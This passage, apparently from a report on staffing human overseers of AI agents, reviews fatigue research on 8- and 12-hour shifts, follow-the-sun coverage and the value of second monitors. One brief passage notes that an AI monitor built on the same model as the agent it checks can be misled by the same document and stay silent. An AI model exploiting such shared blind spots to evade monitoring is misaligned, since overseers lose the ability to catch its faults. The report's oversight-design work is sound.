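People who watch screens rarely get hurt at work, so injury rates are only a proxy for their mistakes, and the percentages can't be applied to missed faults. But the rise in injuries in the last few hours of a shift is a good reason to test overseers then.

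### Tests of control room operators and nurses

Researchers at NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, tested workers at two sites that changed from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts. In *Extended workdays* (1989), Rosa, Colligan and Lewis studied control room operators at a processing plant that replaced runs of five to seven eight-hour shifts with runs of three or four 12-hour ones. They tested 52 operators on the old schedule and 55 on the new one. Seven months after the change, the operators performed worse and were less alert on the longer shifts, especially at night. The declines were still there after 3.5 years, so they were not just a result of operators needing time to adapt.

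The second site was a natural gas utility, where Rosa and Bonnet found declines in performance and alertness after ten months of 12-hour shifts (*Performance and alertness on 8 h and 12 h rotating shifts*, 1993). Workers missed more signals in a reaction test, and their hands shook more. According to a government summary of the study, they also scored better on two other tests and felt less sleepy than workers on 8-hour shifts, which is hard to reconcile with an overall decline.

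A 12-hour shift can tire operators during the day as well as at night. *Impact of Shift Work and Long Working Hours on Worker Cognitive Functions* gives results for the 60 petrochemical operators whom Kazemi and colleagues tested before and after their shifts. On an attention test, the average number of wrong responses more than doubled over both shifts, from 0.40 to 0.95 on days and from 0.68 to 1.55 on nights. Nobody tested the operators after eight hours, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came in the last four.

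In *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) gave 51 intensive-care nurses in China a three-minute reaction test before a 12-hour shift and after four, eight and 12 hours. Lapses were significantly more common after eight and 12 hours than earlier in the shift. Average reaction time didn't change significantly, and day and night shifts gave similar results.

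Jing and colleagues advise managers to reconsider 12-hour shifts. But if lapses have already increased by the eighth hour, nurses are also impaired at the end of an eight-hour shift. The stronger argument for the shorter shift is that impaired nurses can go home instead of working another four hours.

Ambulance crews report a similar problem. For *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration*, Patterson, Martin and colleagues (2025) texted questions to 388 US clinicians during 4,573 shifts. Fatigue increased by about the same amount over eight-hour and 12-hour shifts, but difficulty concentrating rose significantly only over 12-hour shifts. The clinicians slept for an average of 1.3 hours during a 12-hour shift. An overseer on continuous watch can't sleep, so the same shift could be harder.

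### Why people may prefer the shift that impairs them more

Ito-Masui, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and well-being before and after a shift schedule change*, used wearable sensors and daily surveys to study intensive-care nurses with sleep problems at a Japanese hospital that moved from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts. The study included 43 nurses on the old schedule and 37 on the new one. The median morning well-being score, out of 500, was 222.5 on eight-hour shifts and 250 on twelve-hour shifts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Total time in bed was about the same on both schedules, and the nurses on twelve-hour shifts did no better on reaction tests.

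The old schedule was also a poor example of eight-hour shifts. Nurses sometimes started a night shift eight hours after finishing a day shift, and they averaged 6.5 days off a month, compared with 9.3 on the new schedule. The improvement in well-being may have come from the extra rest, which an employer could also provide with eight-hour shifts by hiring more people.

*Burnout, Sleep, and Sleepiness during Day and Night Shifts* (Shochat, Hadish-Shogan and colleagues, 2019) shows the conflict between satisfaction and alertness most clearly. When 39 airline ground managers moved from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts, their burnout scores fell. The share rated as poor sleepers on a questionnaire dropped from 75% to 42%, although wrist monitors showed no change in their main sleep. However, 36% reported falling asleep unintentionally between 3 and 4 a.m. on 12-hour nights, while none had napped on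 eight-hour nights. They also averaged 3.2 cups of caffeinated drinks on the 12-hour night shift, compared with 0.27 during the same hours of the eight-hour shift.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. People rating their sleep or burnout judge the whole week, including the days off. A test at 4 a.m. measures their condition at that hour, which matters if a fault appears then. The managers could be happier overall and still be more likely to sleep through an alarm.

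*Comparison of eight and 12 hour shifts* reports results that moderately favoured 12-hour workers, except for their alertness at certain times of day. Weinschenk (2024), in *Long shifts in data centers*, reports that data centre staff often prefer 12-hour shifts for the overtime pay and blocks of free time, and warns that shift workers often ignore the risks when they request a schedule. This preference doesn't show that staff can stay alert at 5 a.m., but employers should still take it seriously, since experienced overseers who hate their roster may leave.

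### Rest between shifts and direction of rotation

A badly arranged eight-hour roster can be worse than a good 12-hour one. US air traffic controllers have long used the 2-2-1 schedule of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a night shift. With the shift times in the table above, a controller would start at 3 p.m. on Monday and finish the fifth shift at 7 a.m. on Friday. They would then have 80 hours off, which helps explain the schedule's appeal. But they would have only eight hours off between the second afternoon shift and the first morning shift, and again before the night shift.

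Terenzi and colleagues describe a study in which controllers on this schedule slept for about eight hours before afternoon shifts, five before morning shifts and 2.4 before the night shift. They reached the circadian low after very little sleep, even though no shift was especially long.

In *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a panel of sleep and fatigue experts commissioned by the FAA urges the agency to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule. The panel also recommends enough time off before every shift, for example 10 to 12 hours, and possibly more before a midnight shift. It had ten weeks and analysed January 2024 work records from more than 10,000 controllers.

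The 2-2-1 rotates backward, so each new type of shift starts earlier in the day than the last. The eight-hour roster for Ana and the others rotates forward, from mornings to afternoons to nights, which gives them 24 hours off at each change instead of the eight they would get in reverse order. Forward rotation also suits the body clock, which tends to run slightly longer than 24 hours, making it easier to go to bed later than earlier.

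*Longer Work Shifts, Faster Forward Rotation* describes aircraft inspectors whose employer made every shift 1.5 hours longer and sped up the forward rotation. Afterwards, the inspectors slept more and were more alert. Because the two changes happened together, it is unclear which one helped, but longer shifts don't have to mean less sleep.

The 12-hour roster leaves little time for rest between shifts. An hour's commute each way reduces the 12 hours off to ten at home for sleep, meals and everything else, and a 90-minute commute reduces them to nine. The same commute is less of a problem after an eight-hour shift, although the person makes six round trips in eight days instead of four.

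The journey home can be dangerous as well. Folkard and Lombardi cite a study of medical interns whose odds of a car crash were 2.3 times as high after shifts of more than 24 hours as after shorter ones. An overseer who didn't nap before the first night may have been awake just as long by the end of a 12-hour shift. A taxi or a bed on site would reduce the risk.

Early starts also cut into sleep, because people rarely go to bed early enough to make up for them. A 7 a.m. start is better for the day crew than a 5 a.m. start, but a much later one would keep the night crew at work into the morning and delay their sleep.

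### Consecutive nights and overtime

In the studies that Folkard and Lombardi combined, injury risk was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. The rise over successive day shifts was about half as large. An employer can therefore offset some of the risk of longer shifts by scheduling fewer nights in a row. The extra risk averages about 15% over a run of four nights and 3% over a run of two. The difference is less than half of the 27.5% that a 12-hour shift adds. Aurora's remote staff work up to four 12-hour shifts in a row, which would be a demanding run if all four were nights.

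People often feel sleepiest on the first night, so sleepiness doesn't follow the same pattern as injury risk. Working two nights in a row is a reasonable compromise because it avoids the third and fourth nights, and only half of the nights worked are first nights.

The evidence on overtime itself is limited. Matre and colleagues found only one study of adequate quality, and its result was compatible with anything from a 25% lower risk to a 55% higher one. They also found a 24% higher risk among people who worked more than 55 hours a week, though the data are compatible with no increase.

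Overtime can cover sick leave more easily when shifts last eight hours. Suppose Ana calls in sick before Friday's eight-hour night. Ben can stay until 3 a.m. and Chloe can take over then, so each works 12 hours. This puts a handover in the circadian low, but nobody works a dangerously long shift. If Ana misses a 12-hour night on Wednesday, Ben has already worked all day and is due back at 7 a.m. on Thursday. Chloe can cover the night, but she loses part of her time off and has only 24 hours before her next shift.

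Weinschenk writes that relief shifts like this remain a common source of human error in data centres, and recommends avoiding shifts of more than 12 hours. An employer that uses 12-hour shifts should therefore have rested staff in reserve, because it can't safely ask someone to stay late.

### When each is defensible for a monitoring post

Eight-hour shifts are the safer starting point for a continuous watch at night, provided that the employer

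- rotates shifts forward and allows at least 12 hours between them, with more before a night shift
- gives people at least two full days off after their last night, and three if staffing allows
- encourages a nap on the evening before the first night, since otherwise the later start has little benefit
- pays for enough overlap to hand over open problems properly.

Twelve-hour shifts are defensible for a request queue that is quiet at night, or for a continuous watch in which people spend much of the shift away from the screen. The employer should also

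- schedule no more than two nights in a row
- provide relief for every break, including those between 2 and 6 a.m.
- ban overtime at the end of a shift and keep a rested person available for absences
- make sure that people can get home, sleep and return within the 12 hours off
- plant test faults in the last four hours, and shorten the shift if people miss more of them than they did earlier.

A site that can meet the conditions for 12-hour shifts by day but not by night can use different shift lengths for each. On weekdays, for example, two people could cover 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. in eight-hour shifts, and a third could work an eight-hour night. At weekends, if the system is less active, the site could use 12-hour shifts to give more people the day off.

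## Covering the night from another time zone

An employer whose staff are all in one place needs someone at work or on call between 2 and 6 a.m. **Follow-the-sun staffing** avoids this by passing oversight between sites in different time zones, so each works during its own daytime. For most of the year, 4 a.m. in Atlanta is 4 p.m. in Perth, Western Australia.

### Two sites or three

Two sites usually work 12 hours each. If they are 12 hours apart, both can work from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Three sites about eight hours apart can each work an ordinary day. For example, 9-to-5 days in San Francisco, London and Singapore cover exactly 24 hours in the northern winter. In summer, Singapore works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. instead.

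Two sites must be at least four hours apart to keep everyone off duty between 2 and 6 a.m. local time. With a four-hour difference, though, one site still works until 2 a.m. and the other starts at 6 a.m. Keeping all work between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. requires a difference of at least nine hours, because each site must cover the nine hours when the other is closed.

The table shows when the second city would work if the first worked from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

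| Cities | Second city's hours, northern summer | Second city's hours, northern winter | Avoids 2–6 a.m.? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta and Perth | 7 a.m.–7 p.m. | 8 a.m.–8 p.m. | Yes |
| Atlanta and Sydney | 9 a.m.–9 p.m. | 11 a.m.–11 p.m. | Yes |
| San Francisco and Manila | 10 a.m.–10 p.m. | 11 a.m.–11 p.m. | Yes |
| London and Auckland | 6 a.m.–6 p.m. | 8 a.m.–8 p.m. | Yes, just |
| London and Sydney | 4 a.m.–4 p.m. | 6 a.m.–6 p.m. | Only in winter |
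| Atlanta and London | Midnight–noon | Midnight–noon | No |

London and Sydney change their clocks in opposite directions, so the difference between them varies from nine to 11 hours. During the London summer, when the gap is nine hours, the London team can hand over at 9 p.m. so that Sydney doesn't have to start before 6 a.m.

Clock changes can also leave a post empty. The United States moves its clocks forward two or three weeks before Britain does. If Singapore switches to its summer hours only when London does, San Francisco will finish an hour before Singapore starts each day during those weeks. Employers should write the roster in Coordinated Universal Time, which never changes, and check it before each clock change.

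### Emory's night shift in Australia

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, has a central room where nurses and doctors monitor intensive-care patients in several hospitals. Night work caused dissatisfaction, according to *Turning "Night into Day"* (Hiddleson, Buchman and Coiera, 2019), so in 2016 Emory sent some of these clinicians to Sydney for a six-month pilot. In Sydney's summer they had to work from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m., so Emory chose Perth for the permanent programme (Bennett, 2018, *Turning night into day*).

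A doctor and a nurse in Perth covered three or four nights a week with two nurses in Atlanta, who still worked through the night. An Atlanta team covered the other nights without Perth.

The best evidence on alertness comes from a test in which people connect circles in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as they can. *New healthcare delivery models* (Hiddleson and Buchman, 2017) gives average times on this test, in seconds, at the start and end of 12-hour shifts.

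| Shift | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nights | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| Days in Australia, with jet lag | 19.9 | 20.5 |
| Days in Australia, after adjusting | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The clinicians slowed down by about a fifth over a night shift and not at all over an Australian day shift once they had adjusted. The pilot had only seven participants, all volunteers, and no control group. People get faster at this test with practice, which could explain why the clinicians started their Australian shifts faster, but not why they slowed down over a night. Even the slowest average was well below the 49 to 75 seconds that Hiddleson and Buchman call typical, so it is unclear what a four-second difference would mean for a patient.

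Emory also planned to measure stress hormones, sleepiness, and the number and urgency of video sessions with patients. Emory University's registry entry for the study, *Turning Night Into Day*, lists these measures but no results. Robeznieks reports in *With eICU, physicians in Australia monitor patients in Atlanta* that the full analysis was still unfinished when the Perth site opened.

The claims about retention are anecdotal. Timothy Buchman, who co-founded the programme, says that everyone who went asked to go again, and his colleague Cheryl Hiddleson expected it to help with recruitment, but neither gives retention figures. Some of the enthusiasm was probably for Australia itself. Beijing and Singapore are in the same time zone as Perth, but Bennett reports that when Buchman asked staff who would like to spend a couple of months in Beijing, nobody raised a hand. A couple of people did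 for Singapore, and everyone did for Australia.

Colleagues may also be quicker to ask for help. A doctor in Perth told Fox News, in *Hospital ICUs bring daylight to night shifts*, that he got more calls because people no longer felt bad about waking somebody. Nobody appears to have counted the calls, but a nurse's hesitation to phone a doctor at 3 a.m. can put patients at risk, and an overseer of AI agents could hesitate for the same reason.

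Sending staff abroad also uses up working time. Staff in the pilot had a week free of duties after each flight. If Emory kept that rule for its later rotations of eight to 16 weeks, staff would spend 12% to 22% of each rotation adjusting, counting the week after the flight home as part of the rotation.

### Reading American night scans by day

Radiology has used this arrangement on a much larger scale. By mid-2005, the Idaho company NightHawk had 30 radiologists, typically US citizens, reading scans in Sydney and Zurich for 693 American hospitals, according to American Medical News (2005).

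Two studies suggest how many errors daytime reading might avoid. In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), senior doctors checked 10,090 scans that 32 radiologists in advanced training had read outside normal hours. The error rate was 2.0% by day and 3.0% at night, rising to 3.7% in the second half of night assignments. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found a smaller gap among fully trained specialists at a US company that reads scans remotely. On complex scans, the rate of major disagreements with the hospital's final report was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. On common scans, the rates were almost the same.

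Neither study tested radiologists working abroad. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2011) did so in *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service*. They confirmed 227 errors in 126,449 cases (0.18%) at their own company, and estimated that the rate of clinically significant errors stayed below 1% after allowing for unreported errors. That is reassuring, but they did not compare their radiologists with tired ones at the American hospitals. The 0.18% also can't be compared fairly with the trainees' 3.0%, because senior doctors checked all the trainees' scans, whereas Agrawal and colleagues relied largely on hospitals to report disagreements.

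Daytime reading abroad therefore appears feasible and reasonably accurate, but nobody has shown that it is better than a local night shift. Companies sometimes write as if this had been shown. For example, Everlight Radiology's *Urgent 24/7 radiology reporting* advertises "awake and alert" radiologists in other time zones but gives no error rates.

### Handover between sites

Software companies with offices on several continents often pass responsibility for their servers from one office to the next. This suits them because engineers already repair servers remotely and don't need a licence to do it. The evidence for this practice comes mainly from engineers' experience, not from measurements of errors.

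Handovers are difficult in the middle of a repair. At 5 p.m., an engineer in London may have spent three hours on a fault and ruled out six causes. A colleague just starting work in San Francisco knows only what the engineer has written down or explained.

Three sites need three handovers a day, compared with two for a single site on 12-hour shifts, and the people involved are never in the same room. But nobody hands over at the end of a night shift.

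- Overlap the shifts by half an hour, and hold the usual joint review of open problems by video call.
- Keep one log in one time zone. Emory set its computers in Australia to Atlanta time.
- Leave the outgoing person in charge until the incoming one confirms. If nobody confirms, the outgoing person should call a backup or pause the system.
- If a repair is at a delicate stage, let the person doing it finish that stage first.

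Distant staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The radiologists Agrawal and colleagues describe got little feedback, particularly on minor errors. *NightHawk Offers Model for QA*, in Radiology Business, describes how NightHawk's radiologists started to miss more cases of appendicitis. A quality review traced the problem to a workstation fault that made the appendix hard to see, whereas an employer that looked only at error rates might have blamed the radiologists.

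### Licences, data and team size

Emory avoided most licensing problems by sending its own staff. The Australian authorities had no objection as long as the visitors didn't treat Australian patients. According to Axis Imaging News, a radiology group in Sacramento also sent its own radiologists abroad, to Barcelona, because it didn't want to put its name to the work of people it couldn't control.

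Payment rules can reduce the savings. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, doesn't pay for work radiologists do abroad, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Overseas radiologists therefore write preliminary reports, and a radiologist in the United States reads the scans again. The second reading catches errors, but the hospital needs two radiologists for each scan.

People who review an AI agent's requests rarely need a professional licence, but the requests may contain customers' private data. Under EU law, letting someone in another country view personal data can count as transferring it there, even if no copy leaves the original server. Emory used a private circuit and kept patient records on its own network. A second site also gives more people the power to approve an agent's actions, so it needs the same security as the first.

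Small sites are vulnerable to absences. The earlier example of one round-the-clock post needed four people averaging 42 hours a week. Two sites could cover the same hours with two people each, but if one person fell ill, their colleague at that site would have to work 12 hours every day. Adding a spare person at each site would bring the total to six, while a single site could add one spare for a total of five. Follow-the-sun staffing also doesn't remove weekend work.

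### The dispute over Waymo's Philippine centres

Of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned, only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre has an outage, the others take over its work. The company says a mix of local and international staff will support 24-hour operation as it expands around the world.

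Waymo's letter doesn't say that the Philippine staff work only in local daytime. Manila is well placed to cover San Francisco's night, but noon in San Francisco is 3 or 4 a.m. in Manila. If the Philippine centres supply half of the 70 or so agents on duty then, as they do overall, about 35 people are answering requests during their circadian low. The letter mentions a 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift, but that doesn't show whether the Philippine staff work at night, because if those are Arizona times, the shift runs from noon to 9 p.m. in Manila.

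Offshore work can therefore simply move the night shift to another country. If an AI company hired reviewers in Manila to cover San Francisco's summer office hours, when its agents might send the most requests, the reviewers would work from midnight to 8 a.m. Manila time.

Waymo also reserves its hardest cases, those involving collisions or the police, for its US-based event response team. The team works from Arizona and Michigan, which are two or three hours apart, less than the four hours needed to avoid the circadian low. If the vehicles run all night, someone on the team must therefore be on duty or on call during that low.

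Markey's objections are about safety and security, not fatigue. His office argues that distance adds delay, that foreign laws may apply to the work, and that the Philippine staff don't hold US driving licences. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from its overseas centres and 150 from its American ones. It argues that the network route matters more than distance, since its Arizona and Michigan centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

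A vehicle travelling at 25 mph covers about a metre in the extra 100 milliseconds. That distance could matter if someone were steering remotely, but Waymo's agents only advise the vehicle. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. It also reports a 300-millisecond delay from vehicle to assistant at Motional, which has no overseas assistants. The better criticism is that Waymo gave only median delays when Markey had asked for the worst case.

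The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) raises further concerns about language, road signs and the privacy of conversations in the vehicles. Its example of the danger is a fatal crash in California that involved a truck driver, not a remote assistant. Waymo says its Philippine agents have local driving licences, at least upper-intermediate English and training in American road rules. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so that case is not evidence against overseas staff.

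Waymo already measures whether its agents' answers are correct. Error rates by site and local hour, if Waymo published them, would be better evidence of safety than where an agent took a driving test, and would also show whether agents make more mistakes at 4 a.m. The legal objection is harder to answer with data. Waymo describes its encryption and access controls but doesn't say which country's courts would deal with an agent who misused their access.

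### When a second site beats a night shift

A second site is worth having if it passes all five of these checks.

1. **Local hours.** Write out every shift in local time for each combination of clocks during the year. Nobody should work between 2 and 6 a.m., and preferably nobody should start before 7 a.m. or finish after 10 p.m.
2. **Authority.** The second site must have the permissions and expertise to make the decisions that arise on its shift. If it has to wake someone at the first site for every hard case, the hardest decisions still happen at night.
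3. **Staff.** Each site needs enough people to cover illness and holidays without sending the work back to the other site's night. An existing office makes this much easier.
4. **Accuracy.** Plant the same faults on the home night shift and at the second site, including some that begin shortly before a handover. Suppose the night shift misses 14% of them. The second site misses 8% of those that begin on its own shift and 20% of those it inherits. If a quarter are inherited, it misses 11% overall and wins, but if half are, it misses 14% and has no advantage until handovers improve.
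5. **Cost.** Compare the second site with cheaper ways to reduce the same risk, such as holding more actions until morning or adding breaks at night. If only a few requests a night need an answer before 9 a.m., opening an office in Perth is an expensive way to answer them.

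## Adding a second monitor

An employer that can't move its night work to another time zone can put a second monitor on the night shift, so that one may catch a fault the other misses. There are four common ways to do this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared watch | Two people watch the same display | Each may rely on the other |
| Review in sequence | One person checks an agent's request, then another checks it | The second may trust the first |
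| Active and standby | One person watches while a colleague rests or does other work | The standby doesn't know what has been happening |
| Person and automated monitor | Software flags problems, and a person looks for any it missed | The person may stop looking |

### How much a second monitor helps

Suppose two people each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². But people often miss the same faults. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same faults.

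To include *r*, let *X*₁ be 1 if the first person misses the fault and 0 if not, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second person. The probability that both miss is the average of *X*₁*X*₂, which equals *p*² plus the covariance of the two variables. Each has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so by the definition of correlation their covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*). Therefore

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

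Subtracting this from *p* leaves *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so the second person catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the faults that the first misses. The inputs in this table are invented.

| Pair | Each misses | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rested, unrelated misses | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Rested, related misses | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Tired, unrelated misses | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Tired, related misses | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

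The tired pair in the last row does about as well as one rested person, who misses 20%. Adding the second tired person helps, since one tired person alone misses 30%. But correlation raises the miss rate more than tiredness does here, because the rested pair with correlated misses does worse than the tired pair with uncorrelated ones.

Night work raises *p* because people are less alert. It also raises *r*, because two people who started work together tend to become drowsy together. Suppose each is alert half the time, missing 10% of faults, and drowsy half the time, missing 50%, so each misses 30% on average. If they are always drowsy at the same time, they both miss the same 13% of faults, even if neither influences the other. That figure falls to 5% if one is always alert while the other is drowsy.

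Some of the correlation between the two monitors' misses has nothing to do with the time of day. A faint warning sign is hard for anyone to see, and a broken sensor hides a fault from both of them.

The formula is also correct only if either person can raise the alarm alone, which increases false alarms. If each wrongly reports 5% of normal readings, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair wrongly reports almost 10%. People must also watch as carefully with a colleague as they do alone, and several experiments suggest that they don't.

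### Whether people try less hard in pairs

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an early experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But people often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present.

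Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA, tested whether a second person helps when both have an automated aid. In the study, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

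On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If the two people's misses had been independent, pairs would have missed about a tenth of the unannounced events instead of almost a third, and the study would probably have detected a difference that large.

The second person also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties, so someone who only had to monitor might have helped more. Professional crews made similar errors in a related NASA simulation, but it included no lone pilots for comparison.

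Reminding people to check the aid's instructions didn't help. Teaching them about the errors people make with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events. Training may therefore help an overseer question a bad recommendation without helping them notice an unannounced problem.

People can also loaf when they work in sequence. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A second reviewer of an AI agent's requests has the same reason to relax if the first is usually right.

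### Trials of double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested second checks more directly. In *independent* double-checking, each nurse separately verifies details such as the drug and dose. In *primed* checking, one nurse tells the other what to expect, which makes it easier for both to make the same mistake.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses gave simulated doses with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes independently checking each other's work.

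| Nurses | Errors found by single checks | Errors found by independent double checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, double checks would have found about 89% of the errors. If the nurses checked as carefully in pairs as alone, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.49, close to the invented 0.5 above.

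The less experienced nurses apparently didn't, though their drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance. Even perfectly correlated errors can't make a pair miss more than one person would, so if the drop is real, working in pairs must have made these nurses less careful. The trial also found that their own detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They may have relied on the second nurse to catch anything they missed.

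For the experienced nurses, the implied correlation is only about 0.17, and the second check caught roughly half of the errors that one nurse would have missed. That is a large benefit, but each set of medicines took five minutes longer.

Earlier evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

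Independent checks are also difficult on real wards. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a commentary on the 2026 trial, nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent double checks on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the nurses worked independently. Some researchers now want fewer routine second checks, and the ISRCTN trial registry lists a British study of how wards could reduce them.

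Approving an AI agent's request is more like checking a dose than watching a display, because the reviewer has a specific decision to make and knows when to make it. These results support a second review for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, but not for every request, which would use up both reviewers' capacity and encourage each to rely on the other.

### Software as the second monitor

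An automated monitor doesn't get sleepy at 4 a.m., so its misses shouldn't coincide with a tired person's drowsy spells. But it can make the person less attentive. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did the flight task with or without the automated aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six.

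Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

Cymek and colleagues found a similar effect with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, then five defects went unmarked. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

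Both groups spent about the same time on each image and looked at about the same area. The students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. An employer that measures how long reviewers keep a page open would therefore not detect the problem.

A person and the robot together still missed fewer defects than either did alone. Of the 96 defects on the boards, people working alone missed about 19 and the robot missed five. Together they missed only about 1.7, assuming that the person left the robot's correct marks in place. If people had stayed as attentive as those working alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8, so the loss of attention roughly doubled the number of defects that got past both.

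An AI monitor can also share weaknesses with the agent it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model. If a document misleads both, the monitor won't alert anyone, and the human overseer may assume that nothing is wrong.

### One controller alone at night

Two incidents at American airports show different dangers of having only one person on duty. Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. The only controller in the tower had cleared the flight for take-off and then turned away to do administrative work. He had slept for about two hours before his shift.

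The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the pilots, who didn't notice that they were on the wrong runway. FAA guidance called for two controllers on that shift. A second controller might have seen the mistake, but only if one of the two had kept watching the runway after giving the clearance instead of turning to paperwork.

Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners landed safely at Washington National Airport without help from the tower because its only controller, a supervisor on his fourth consecutive night shift, had fallen asleep. The US transportation secretary ordered the airport to have a second controller overnight. After more cases of sleeping controllers that spring, the FAA added a second overnight controller at more than two dozen towers and raised the minimum rest between shifts from eight hours to nine.

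A colleague in the room can easily notice that someone is asleep, even if neither of them would reliably spot a faint fault. Simple software can do part of this job by prompting the overseer to press a button every few minutes and calling someone else if they don't respond. However, a person can press a button without understanding what is on the display.

### What is lost when the second person is resting

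Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having both pilots on duty. It concluded that this level of safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, identify several things that the lone pilot loses:

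- **Cross-checks.** In a simulator, one lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport for an emergency diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.
- **Someone to notice illness or sleep.** In an older experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can yet detect everything a colleague would. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late.
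- **A colleague who is ready to help.** Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The waking pilot also has to catch up on what has happened, and explaining it adds to the lone pilot's work during an emergency.
- **Breaks.** The lone pilot can't leave to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

The project also studied five crews in an A320 simulator (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*). The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep, and from 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer rested. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. The researchers interrupted the other three after 67 minutes by simulating an airport closure, then an engine fire three minutes later.

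Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Some moved less or called the cabin less often than they wanted to, for fear of waking their colleague. One captain became less sleepy when the first officer returned, partly because he was no longer alone.

The interrupted crews were about as quick as the others to carry out the first steps against the fire. But in one interrupted crew, the first officer didn't feel fit to act after waking, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. The study was too small for statistical tests. The captains were short of sleep and couldn't use caffeine or snacks, so they may have been more tired than on a normal flight.

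An employer should not count a resting overseer as a second monitor, because only one person is monitoring while the other sleeps. A backup asleep at home would take even longer to help. If the system can't reach a safe state until the resting person has recovered from sleep inertia and heard what happened, someone else has to be awake. The resting person should sleep in another room so that the one on duty can move around and talk.

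EASA now plans to develop new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights and learn from the results before considering smaller crews. An AI company that wants to replace a second overseer with software should likewise run the two together until it knows what each misses.

### Keeping monitors independent

1. **Stagger start times.** One seat could change over at 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., and the other at 9 a.m., 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. At 5 a.m., one person would have been on duty for six hours and the other for four, and neither handover would fall between 2 and 6 a.m. The drawback is that one night worker doesn't finish until 9 a.m. Both are still working through the circadian low, so staggering reduces the correlation without eliminating it.
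2. **Mix first and later nights.** Pair someone on their first night with someone on their second. First and later nights tire people in different ways, so the two are less likely to be at their worst together.
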